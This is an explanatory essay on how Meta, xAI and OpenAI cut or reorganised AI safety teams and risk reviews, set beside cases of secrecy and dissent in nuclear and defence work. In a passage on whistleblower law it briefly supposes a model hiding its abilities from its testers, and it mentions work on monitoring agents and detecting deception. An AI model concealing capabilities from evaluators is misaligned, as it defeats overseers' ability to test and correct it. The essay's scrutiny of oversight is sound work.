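Meta has broken up two such teams. In September 2022, while cutting costs, it disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for possible ethical problems with its products (Fortune, 2022). In November 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team, after laying off some of the members earlier that year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*.

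This time the company argued for integration directly. It wanted to "enhance collaboration and proximity to core product development", according to Computing. Most members went to the generative AI group, which builds products that generate text and images, and others went to AI infrastructure. A spokesman, Jon Carvill, said they would continue to support responsible AI work across Meta, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*. These statements leave unclear who took over each task and whether any of the former members could still delay a product.

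Meta's later changes to its risk reviews are easier to judge. The reviews mostly cover privacy and the safety of social media features, so they are quite different from tests of a frontier model, but internal documents obtained by NPR, the US public radio network, show that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety as well. Under the old system, risk assessors had to approve an update before a product team could release it to billions of users. Under the new one, Allyn and Bond reported in May 2025, the team usually fills in a questionnaire and gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then checks its own compliance. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. The documents give the share of automated assessments as up to 90%.

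Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that it audits the automated system's decisions. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, called NPR's report a mischaracterisation and said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said that people write the rules in advance, for example on deleting data, and the system applies them. Anything the system flags or the rules don't cover goes to a person.

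Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so the dispute is mainly over what to call them. A computer that checks a rule every time may well be more reliable than a tired reviewer. But a product team that can launch after checking its own compliance no longer needs an assessor's approval, so an independent assessor can no longer delay the launch. Krieger warned that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks.

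The European Union may offer a useful comparison because, according to an internal announcement, Meta's headquarters in Ireland would still make decisions about products and user data in the EU. If human reviewers in Ireland kept finding serious problems that the automated system had let through elsewhere, Meta would have good reason to bring back more human reviews.

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Protti told staff the jobs were cut because technology could now handle routine work. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the number at more than 100, while Shibu's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025) reported an unspecified number. Protti wrote that by March 2026 AI was doing the first pass in most cases, while experts checked its accuracy and concentrated on the hardest problems. He claimed "dramatically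 better outcomes" but gave no figures.

Meta has published figures of this kind for content moderation, which is a different job from risk review. A spokesperson said that its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and caught 10% more violations, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Employees complained in the same article that the tools handled languages other than English badly, a problem that may not show in an average. Even so, outsiders would learn more from a similar comparison for risk reviews than from Protti's description.

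### xAI and the idea that safety is everyone's job

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, had very little safety staff to integrate. Its safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, whereas OpenAI and other competitors had several dozen, according to insiders whose account heise online's *Media report* took from The Washington Post. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4 without the customary safety report. It said it had tested the model internally but gave no details, Fortune (2025) reported.

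Musk announced a restructuring of xAI in February 2026, shortly after it merged with his rocket company, SpaceX. Fortune (2026) reported that half of the twelve founders had left by then, including Jimmy Ba, who led both research and safety. Musk said that xAI had parted with some people to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

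Two anonymous former employees gave harsher accounts. One told Field (2026), in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, that the company had let the safety team go and that little review remained beyond basic filters for things such as child sexual abuse material. The other said that engineers put their changes straight into the live product, and that for a long time no human reviewed them. Both had left the company, so they may have had grievances. But the new organisation chart, which Musk shared, showed four product areas and no safety team.

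Musk answered the criticism by saying that safety is everyone's job at xAI. He dismissed separate safety departments as powerless bodies that exist to reassure outsiders, and pointed out that his companies Tesla and SpaceX did without one. He has a point about powerless departments. Safety teams at X, the social network where people use Grok, repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Grok later generated sexualised images of children.

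The comparison with cars and rockets is weaker. US regulators can order Tesla to recall a car, and SpaceX needs a government licence to launch, so people outside the product team can stop either company however it organises its staff. xAI needed no such licence to release Grok. If xAI had moved its safety work into the product teams, it could have named the people now responsible for it and the tests they run, but Musk named neither in his answer.

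Making safety everyone's job also requires that any engineer can report a problem without risking being fired. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, claims in a California lawsuit that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors about the safety of Grok. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he could give a planned presentation on the subject to the company's leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

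## What happens to safety staff when a project becomes secret

Kim took his complaint about Grok to a public court. An engineer with the same worry about a classified project could not freely describe the system to a judge, or even to their own lawyer. Secrecy limits who may check a system and whom they may warn, and it can shut out safety staff even when nobody wants weaker checks. But governments and companies have serious reasons for keeping projects secret.

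### The case for telling fewer people

A model's weights are the numbers it learned during training. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the training, and can retrain the copy so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Training methods are even easier to take, because an engineer can explain a good one in a single conversation.

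In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets. They said he had copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with companies in China. Foreign entities try to steal classified US information and technology thousands of times a year, according to k4i's *GAO Finds Critical Gaps in DOD Industrial Security Program*, a summary of work by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. That figure covers every kind of classified technology, so it is only a rough guide to the threat to AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a study by the research institute RAND, which found that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from a determined state without government help.

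Each person with access adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose everyone on a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking something vital, through malice, blackmail or carelessness. If these chances are independent, a project with 50 people has a 4.9% chance of a leak in a year, and one with 1,000 people has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1,000). Background checks lower the risk but don't remove it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who gave the Soviet Union details of the American atomic bomb, had official permission to work on it.

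By the same calculation, adding ten safety staff to a project of 200 people raises the yearly risk of a leak from about 18% to 19%, while adding ten to a project of ten doubles it from 1% to 2%. So the fear of leaks is a much better reason for keeping safety staff off a tiny project than off a large one. Safety staff may be riskier than average, because they often need access to the weights or to a version of the model that rarely refuses. But if a manager has let in 200 people and no safety researchers, the reason is probably something other than the fear of leaks.

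Secrecy can also make safety work possible, because some of it, such as a full study of the nuclear-weapons risk, needs a classified setting.

### How clearance and need-to-know work

A 2009 US executive order sets three conditions for seeing classified information. A government agency must have found the person eligible, which is what people usually mean by a clearance. The person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Officials must also have decided that the person needs this particular information for an authorised government task, a condition known as "need to know". A top-secret clearance therefore doesn't entitle anyone to read every top-secret document.

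Investigators look into a security clearance applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, which can take months. Foreign citizens can normally get only limited access, and only in unusual cases. A private company needs a clearance of its own before it can do classified work on its premises.

Suppose an AI company with ten safety researchers agrees to adapt a model for an intelligence agency. Three of the researchers are foreign citizens and four are still waiting for a clearance, so only the other three can work on the model. The agency lets them test it but decides that they don't need to know what analysts will use it for, which leaves them guessing which of its mistakes would matter. The company has dismissed nobody and can truthfully say that it employs ten safety researchers.

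Safety staff who find a fault in a secret project can't ask colleagues outside the project for help, although one of those colleagues may have spent years on that kind of fault. They also can't describe it to a friend at METR, which evaluates AI models. If their managers dismiss the concern, they can't publish it, and leaking it could be a crime.

An agency can also revoke a person's clearance, which usually removes them from the project and often ends their employment. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears appeals from dismissed federal employees could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. Since 2014, US law has forbidden agencies to revoke an employee's clearance to retaliate for a lawful report, but the motive is hard to prove when the evidence is also secret.

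Outsiders learn very little even when someone does check a secret project. In December 2025 the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General, completed its *Evaluation of a Classified program FY 24-1* (2025). The public can see the title, date and report number, but there is no redacted version. Outsiders therefore know that someone from outside the programme examined it, but not what they found.

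### The Franck Report

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the project that built the atomic bomb, wrote to the government about the bomb's first use. They weren't safety staff, but they too wanted to warn of a danger that the public didn't know existed. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start a nuclear arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries, in a desert or on a barren island.

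They also doubted that secrecy would protect the United States for long. They wrote that physicists elsewhere already knew the basic science and might overcome the American head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. That fits their forecast, but information from Fuchs helped the Soviets, so the test also supports the people who worried about spies.

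The Franck Report was stamped SECRET and carried a warning that it was illegal to show it to anyone unauthorised. The scientists who wrote it could appeal only to officials inside the project. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's work in Chicago, attached a note criticising the report for leaving out the lives that the bomb would probably save. According to the Nuclear Museum, it is uncertain whether Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, ever saw the report. The Interim Committee, a secret group that advised on the bomb, had already recommended using the bomb against Japan without warning.

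The committee also had a scientific panel of four physicists, including Compton. On 16 June they wrote that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". But they shared the concern in the Franck Report about other countries' trust, and the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the Franck Report, later recalled feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

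The panel's members were cleared scientists who understood the bomb and disagreed with the seven scientists' advice, so secrecy doesn't explain why the government rejected it. An open debate might well have ended the same way. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the bombings, though the war was ending by then. But secrecy kept the seven scientists from taking their advice to anyone else, and it probably kept them from learning that the committee had already made its recommendation. None of them seems to have lost his job over the report.

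Secrecy also affected what the public later read. Rabinowitch asked in January 1946 for permission to publish the Franck Report, and officials required eight changes. The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that some changes concerned technical matters, such as the importance of thorium, but others were purely political. Officials deleted the warning that a surprise attack could ruin the chances of an international agreement. They also blacked out one sentence so heavily that Wellerstein could read it only after finding an original copy in 2014. It said the scientists feared that other nations might come to see the United States as "a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein was not quite sure of the word "nascent". He saw no security reason for removing the sentence.

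The 2009 executive order forbids officials from classifying information to hide a mistake or prevent embarrassment, but the people best placed to notice a violation have promised not to talk about what they see.

### Two disputes at the nuclear laboratories

Two later cases often appear in accounts of silenced nuclear scientists, but secrecy explains much less of them.

In 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had John Gofman set up a research programme on radiation and health at Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California. In 1969 he and his colleague Arthur Tamplin argued that the official radiation limit was far too high and should be cut at least tenfold. They estimated that if every American received the permitted dose, it would cause about 16,000 extra cancers a year, and they later doubled the figure. Tamplin then lost most of his research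 staff, and Gofman later lost funding for his cancer research and left Livermore in 1973. The laboratory denied that it was punishing them.

Gofman and Tamplin had presented their estimate at an open scientific conference and repeated it before Congress. The commission's scientists disputed it in public. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee put the most likely figure at about 6,000 cancer deaths a year, well below theirs, but agreed that the limit was unnecessarily high. Commission officials had earlier pressed Tamplin not to include an estimate of infant deaths from nuclear fallout in an article for general readers. The estimate was not a state secret, and the officials were trying to control publicity.

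Alvin Weinberg had run the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee since 1955. In the early 1970s he pressed the Atomic Energy Commission on whether the emergency cooling systems of large reactors would work. In his memoir, *The First Nuclear Era* (1994), he recalled that Chet Holifield, a powerful congressman on the joint committee for atomic energy, told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost his post in 1973. The account of this conversation is his own, and he and the commission also disagreed about reactor design. He championed a molten-salt reactor, while the commission funded a competing design.

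Again, secrecy played little part. The commission held public hearings on emergency cooling in 1972 and 1973, and Oak Ridge experts voiced their doubts there. All three men were hurt because the commission both promoted nuclear power and paid the laboratories that studied its dangers. Publishing every document would not have changed who controlled the laboratories' budgets. Congress broke up the commission in 1974 and gave nuclear regulation to a separate agency.

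### The Pentagon's test office

Secrecy can worsen a staff cut made for other reasons, and the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is an example. Congress created the office in 1983 to check, independently of the military services, whether weapons work in realistic conditions. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he expected to save $300 million a year.

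His reasons for cutting the office were therefore speed and cost, which Microsoft and Meta managers also gave for some of their cuts. Former senior defence officials thought the cut could get weapons to troops sooner, but at the risk of losing independent oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. The office's last two directors, who were hardly neutral but knew what its staff did, wrote in War on the Rocks that the Pentagon should combine new testing tools with experienced people.

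A year later, GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to GAO briefing slides cited in a letter from critics in Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173, for which GAO found several causes. The number of programmes per post therefore rose from roughly two to nearly six. The real change was probably smaller, because not every post was filled. Military Times counted 82 civilians in the office just before the order.

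GAO found that the office had lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder for the remaining staff to oversee classified programmes. Even staff with the clearance and the need to know can lawfully open classified documents only in a secure room. GAO also asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of classified programmes and of those in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route. By February 2026 the office had only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts on its oversight list, and its staff worried that the military services might use this route to avoid tests.

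When a company cuts its safety staff, academics or journalists can sometimes test the product, but nobody outside the government can test a classified weapon. The public had relied on the office's unclassified annual reports, but by 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of them from the office's website, according to the congressional critics. Congress had ordered the office to report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, but the office had not done so by May, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

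### Commercial models on classified networks

None of the well-known removals of AI safety staff has been shown to result from a project becoming classified. The companies cited reorganisation, cost, speed or breaches of confidentiality. Less well-known cases may exist, but outsiders would have trouble spotting them, because a company could exclude a researcher without a dismissal by never putting them forward for a clearance.

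There are more opportunities for such cases now that AI companies supply models for secret government work. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed with the Pentagon to run its models on classified networks. Anthropic had an earlier agreement but was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It said it would go to court if the government designated it a supply chain risk, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. The dispute was about what the military could do with the models, and had little to do with which employees could check them.

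In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, OpenAI promised that engineers with security clearances would help the government, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". The company kept control of its safety systems, including classifiers, which are automated filters that check how people use a model. It would run the models only in the cloud, where it can update these filters itself. It also said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

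Including safety staff is better than leaving them out, and it shows that a company can ask for them when it negotiates a secret contract. OpenAI also claimed that other companies had removed safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies in their national security work. That claim warrants some caution because OpenAI was describing its competitors.

The promise is also vague. OpenAI did not give the number of cleared safety researchers or say whether they could stop a use they thought dangerous. Being "in the loop" could mean reading every alert as it arrives or attending a meeting once a month. Need-to-know rules may also keep them from judging whether a use is dangerous. An analyst who asks the model to match names with addresses could be updating a payroll or tracking protesters. A classifier would receive the same words in both cases, and a safety researcher who doesn't know the purpose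 of the task may be no better able to tell them apart.

For autonomous weapons, the contract relies partly on a Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing in realistic conditions. Hegseth cut the office that independently oversees such tests for major weapons.

### Safety staff inside a government AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse considers a much more extreme case, in which the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. She takes no position on whether this would be wise, but asks how the project could reduce its own dangers. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposed seven "safety features", several of which would give safety staff powers they rarely have in companies.

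One proposal, from Hastings-Woodhouse, is a dissent channel partly modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure. Government agencies already have dissent channels, but some only ensure that leaders hear a complaint. This one would have to resolve the disagreement. A researcher who thinks a training run is dangerous could stay anonymous by sending a surrogate to argue the case. Members of the project's internal audit team from outside the researcher's chain of command could hear it, and the researcher could appeal their decision. Contractors could use the channel too, which matters because the project might draw many of its staff from private companies.

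A separate panel would remove one weakness of the Franck Report's route to Washington. The report was carried mainly by Compton, who criticised it in his covering note and sat on the panel that rejected the alternatives to using the bomb. A separate panel would at least be obliged to answer the dissenters. Anonymity would be harder to guarantee. If only four people have access to an experiment, their managers can probably guess which of them complained.

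The channel would be too slow for an emergency, so Hastings-Woodhouse also wants any worried member of the technical staff to be able to halt a training run immediately. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a board of technical experts would have the final say on resuming. She acknowledges that someone could use this power for sabotage, but requiring senior approval after about an hour would limit the damage.

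The internal audit team would check whether the project followed its safety rules and look for weaknesses in the rules themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a special inspector general could run it, because an ordinary inspector general's office probably lacks the technical knowledge. A different team would estimate the chance of catastrophe before each major step, such as giving a model access to new systems. Its members would not decide whether to take the step, so they would have less reason to bias their estimates. A 1983 National Research Council report on risk assessment did not recommend separating the staff who assess risks from those who make decisions, because the two groups might communicate poorly. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify the separation, and proposes weekly meetings to improve communication.

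The audit team would still need clearances, so the government it was checking would help decide who could join. Foreign experts could more easily take part in her proposed project on verifying international AI agreements, because she would place it outside the core project, with lower security requirements. A government could do the same with other safety research that doesn't need the newest model, such as developing better methods for detecting deception.

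Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that few people have both AI and audit expertise, and that researchers have no established way to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. She also acknowledges that they may be unable to make a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than today's. Following her rules would therefore probably mean pausing the project, perhaps for a long time. She accepts this, but a government that had classified the project to beat China might not.

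She also doubts that the law would protect people who used the dissent channel. The main US protection for employees of civilian contractors began as a trial under a 2013 defence law and became permanent in 2016. It covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A similar law covers defence contractors. Neither covers contractors working for intelligence agencies, for whom Congress passed a separate rule in 2018. All of these laws protect only reports made to certain recipients, such as an inspector general or members of Congress, not to the press. Someone with a security clearance must also follow the rules for handling secrets when making the report.

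The Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower complaints, has said it is "untested" whether the protections extend to dissent channels. The wording of the 2013 law is another obstacle. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that a model is hiding its abilities from its testers, without knowing when or how it would cause harm. That could be a very good reason to pause, but a court may not find the danger "specific". Hastings-Woodhouse points to a proposal that would protect anyone who reasonably believed that a report would make a catastrophe less likely.

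## Whether safety work shrank when OpenAI reorganised its safety teams

Outsiders have much more data on OpenAI's reorganisations than on classified projects, where they have almost none. Between May 2024 and August 2026 the company dissolved, merged or rearranged its safety teams at least six times, and former employees and reporters publicly described most of these changes. If breaking up safety teams tends to reduce safety work, the reduction is most likely to be visible at OpenAI.

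### Superalignment and the promised computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and then its chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". (Compute is the capacity of the chips that train and run models.)

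Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the Superalignment team never received anything close to that share. About six people familiar with the team's work told him that it had to work within an ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. OpenAI's researchers could also ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company or both, and OpenAI did not respond to him. But the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike complained about computing power under his own name.

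One source said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose that the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 was 100 units a year. The team might have expected 20 units a year for four years (80 in total) or 5 units a year (20 in total). OpenAI could also have planned to give it one unit a year for three years and the other 17 in the fourth, in which case it was not yet behind when it dissolved the team. On any even schedule, the team's share of OpenAI's total computing power would have shrunk as capacity grew, because the promise covered only the capacity secured by July 2023. If capacity had doubled every year, 5 units would have been 5% of the total in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth.

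One cause of the shortage may have been Sutskever's quarrel with Sam Altman, the chief executive. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted to dismiss Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its chips. Five of Kahn's sources said the problems then got worse. Another said they had existed from the start, which would make the quarrel a smaller part of the explanation.

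Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote on 17 May that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI told the Superalignment team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development and less on theoretical ways of making future models safe. By their account, the kind of safety work was changing, and Superalignment's long-range research was most at risk of being cut.

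A critic in Lawfare drew the stronger conclusion from that spring's resignations that OpenAI had clearly abandoned its support for work on AI's dangers. The critic argued that people who think AI is deadly serious would not otherwise give up the best place to do that work. But they might also leave because a rival offers better conditions. John Schulman, another co-founder and the head of OpenAI's alignment work, moved to Anthropic that August.

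OpenAI did replace some of what it had dissolved. Later in May it created the board's Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Altman was one of the committee's leaders, and Morris (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that this was awkward so soon after Leike's criticism of the leadership. By September Altman had left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair.

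### AGI Readiness and the first two heads of Preparedness

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the rest of the world were for AGI, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team and moved its work into other departments, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish. It is less clear why OpenAI didn't keep the team going without him. A policy researcher who had worked closely with him left soon afterwards, partly because the team no longer existed. The team's size is unclear. It mostly gave policy advice, so disbanding it probably had little direct effect on how OpenAI tested its models.

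The Preparedness team was much more closely involved in releases. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it up in 2023 to evaluate models for catastrophic risks before their public release. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* reported that OpenAI moved him to another job in its research organisation in July 2024. His new job was on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

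His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, held the post for about eight months. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that he had stepped down three weeks earlier and become "an intern" on a healthcare team. The move looks voluntary, since he had not written code for 11 years and wanted to build things again. A spokesperson said he would probably stay involved in preparedness "in some capacity".

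The reorganisation around him mattered more than his own move. OpenAI had put all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that makes recommendations on releases, with Sandhini Agarwal as chair. It had also divided the preparedness work among several teams, covering areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. Both changes came more than a year before the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up Preparedness.

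### Four changes in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. The same month, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed the end of a different group, whose seven employees promoted the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. OpenAI moved all seven to other teams and gave their leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. This case adds little to the critics' argument, because the team was small and its job was to promote the mission rather than test models. Achiam left in July after almost nine years. He said he had been considering leaving for some time and could work on AI safety from outside a frontier company, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026).

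OpenAI's merger of safety and research was a larger change. On 10 July, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving and that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese as vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, wrote that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

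The company wanted to give safety engineers a say earlier in development. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, also gave staff a more practical reason in his memo. Training had sped up and "release cycles have come down greatly in turn", which increased the demands on safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) also covered the memo, in which Chen described coordination problems. The little-known newsletter aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, objected to the reporting line because Glaese answers to Chen, who is responsible for research. If safety and research conflict, one executive settles the matter before it reaches Altman. OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face break-in ten days after the merger, so the merger was not a response to it.

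The fourth change is disputed. In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* called these changes "staff cuts". The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), drawing on the same report, found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The Next Web's reading seems better, because the Financial Times described work moving between teams. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI and began to study recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

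OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The company gave the same statement to ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). When The Next Web added the denial to its article, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

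The two accounts agree that separate dangers have separate leaders, but differ over whether the people involved still form a team. The spokesperson said these people answer to Jain, but did not name a new head of Preparedness. The important question is whether anyone still assesses all the dangers together. A model that is only moderately good at hacking and at biology might help someone steal a laboratory's data and use it, yet two specialists assessing those abilities separately could each judge the risk tolerable.

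CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Brockman promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The company also spoke of streamlining, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" before OpenAI sold shares to the public. Integration and cost-cutting can both be genuine reasons, but closer integration should leave at least as many people on the work, while cost-cutting usually leaves fewer. Leike told the Financial Times that OpenAI was still neglecting safety for shiny products, and an unnamed source described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not paying enough attention.

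OpenAI has since broken up its separate robotics team, which had nothing to do with checking models for danger. It moved the staff into research and product groups in November 2026, according to Ryan, in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. This makes it more plausible that the safety changes were part of an ordinary corporate habit. In the robotics case, however, OpenAI said it had learned that its general models could handle robot tasks without a separate organisation. A similar finding for safety would be that product and research teams catch as many dangers as a dedicated team did, but Brockman promised only that they would work together more closely.

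### How many people and how many chips

The best-known staffing figure comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost trust in its leaders. He told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained that August. If he was right, the group lost nearly half its members within months. The named departures, among them Schulman, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu, make a large loss credible. But Kokotajlo was estimating from outside the company, and he counted only people who worked on the dangers of AGI, which would exclude someone who wrote filters against misuse of ChatGPT.

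There is almost no data from later years to compare with his estimate. Insiders who compared OpenAI with xAI estimated that OpenAI had several dozen safety staff in 2025. That count and the earlier 16 almost certainly cover different jobs, so the higher number may not mean that the staff grew. News coverage is also a poor guide, because the resignation of a safety leader usually gets reported and the hiring of a new evaluator rarely does. A company that lost ten well-known researchers and hired twenty unknown ones would look from outside as if its safety staff were shrinking.

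The turnover of leaders is better documented. Preparedness had three heads between its founding in 2023 and July 2026, and the third stayed for about five months. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds that Agarwal left in July, and that Wired had found the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's strongest models in the middle of a messy reorganisation. One of Axios' sources saw that summer's executive departures as an overdue clearing out of weak leaders, but the remark was about executives in general, including those in sales, and Axios did not apply it specifically to Heidecke or Agarwal. Even if every one of these changes was sensible, a new head needs time to learn which past worries turned out to matter. If that takes three months, a head who stays for five has two months to use what they learned.

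There is solid evidence that OpenAI broke, or at least badly neglected, one promise of computing power for safety research, but almost no other evidence about how much that research received. The shortage began while the Superalignment team still existed, so the reorganisation did not cause it. Management had already put other work first, and dissolving the team ended an arrangement that was failing. This weakens the claim that reorganisation reduces safety work, but it doesn't help OpenAI's case much, because the research was short of computing power either way.

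The August 2026 estimate that expanded monitoring added 20% to the computing needed for the monitored models differs from the old promise in both its base and the kind of work it covers. If the monitored models used a tenth of OpenAI's capacity, monitoring would take about 2% of the total. Monitoring today's agents also does not solve the problem of controlling much more capable ones. The estimate does show that the company is now willing to spend heavily on some safety work. OpenAI has given no figures that show whether long-range research has gained or lost chips since 2024.

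### Time for testing and the power to delay

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that the description was not very fair. Heidecke said that automation had allowed a good balance. Neither gave a number of days, so they disputed what the report implied about quality but largely did not dispute that testing time had been cut.

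Chen's memo of July 2026 is useful because a senior manager was describing the trend to his own staff. Shorter release cycles need not mean worse tests, but they leave less time per release for work that people must do themselves. If a company goes from a release every six months to one every two months and keeps the same evaluators, each release gets a third as much of their time. The company then has to hire three times as many evaluators, automate two thirds of the work or test less. Chen's memo suggests that the demands had grown, but an outsider can't tell from it which of these OpenAI chose.

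OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work on a task for a long time. During limited use inside OpenAI, staff saw kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed. Running the same tests for more days might not have helped, because a model that works for many hours can go wrong in ways that never appear in a short test.

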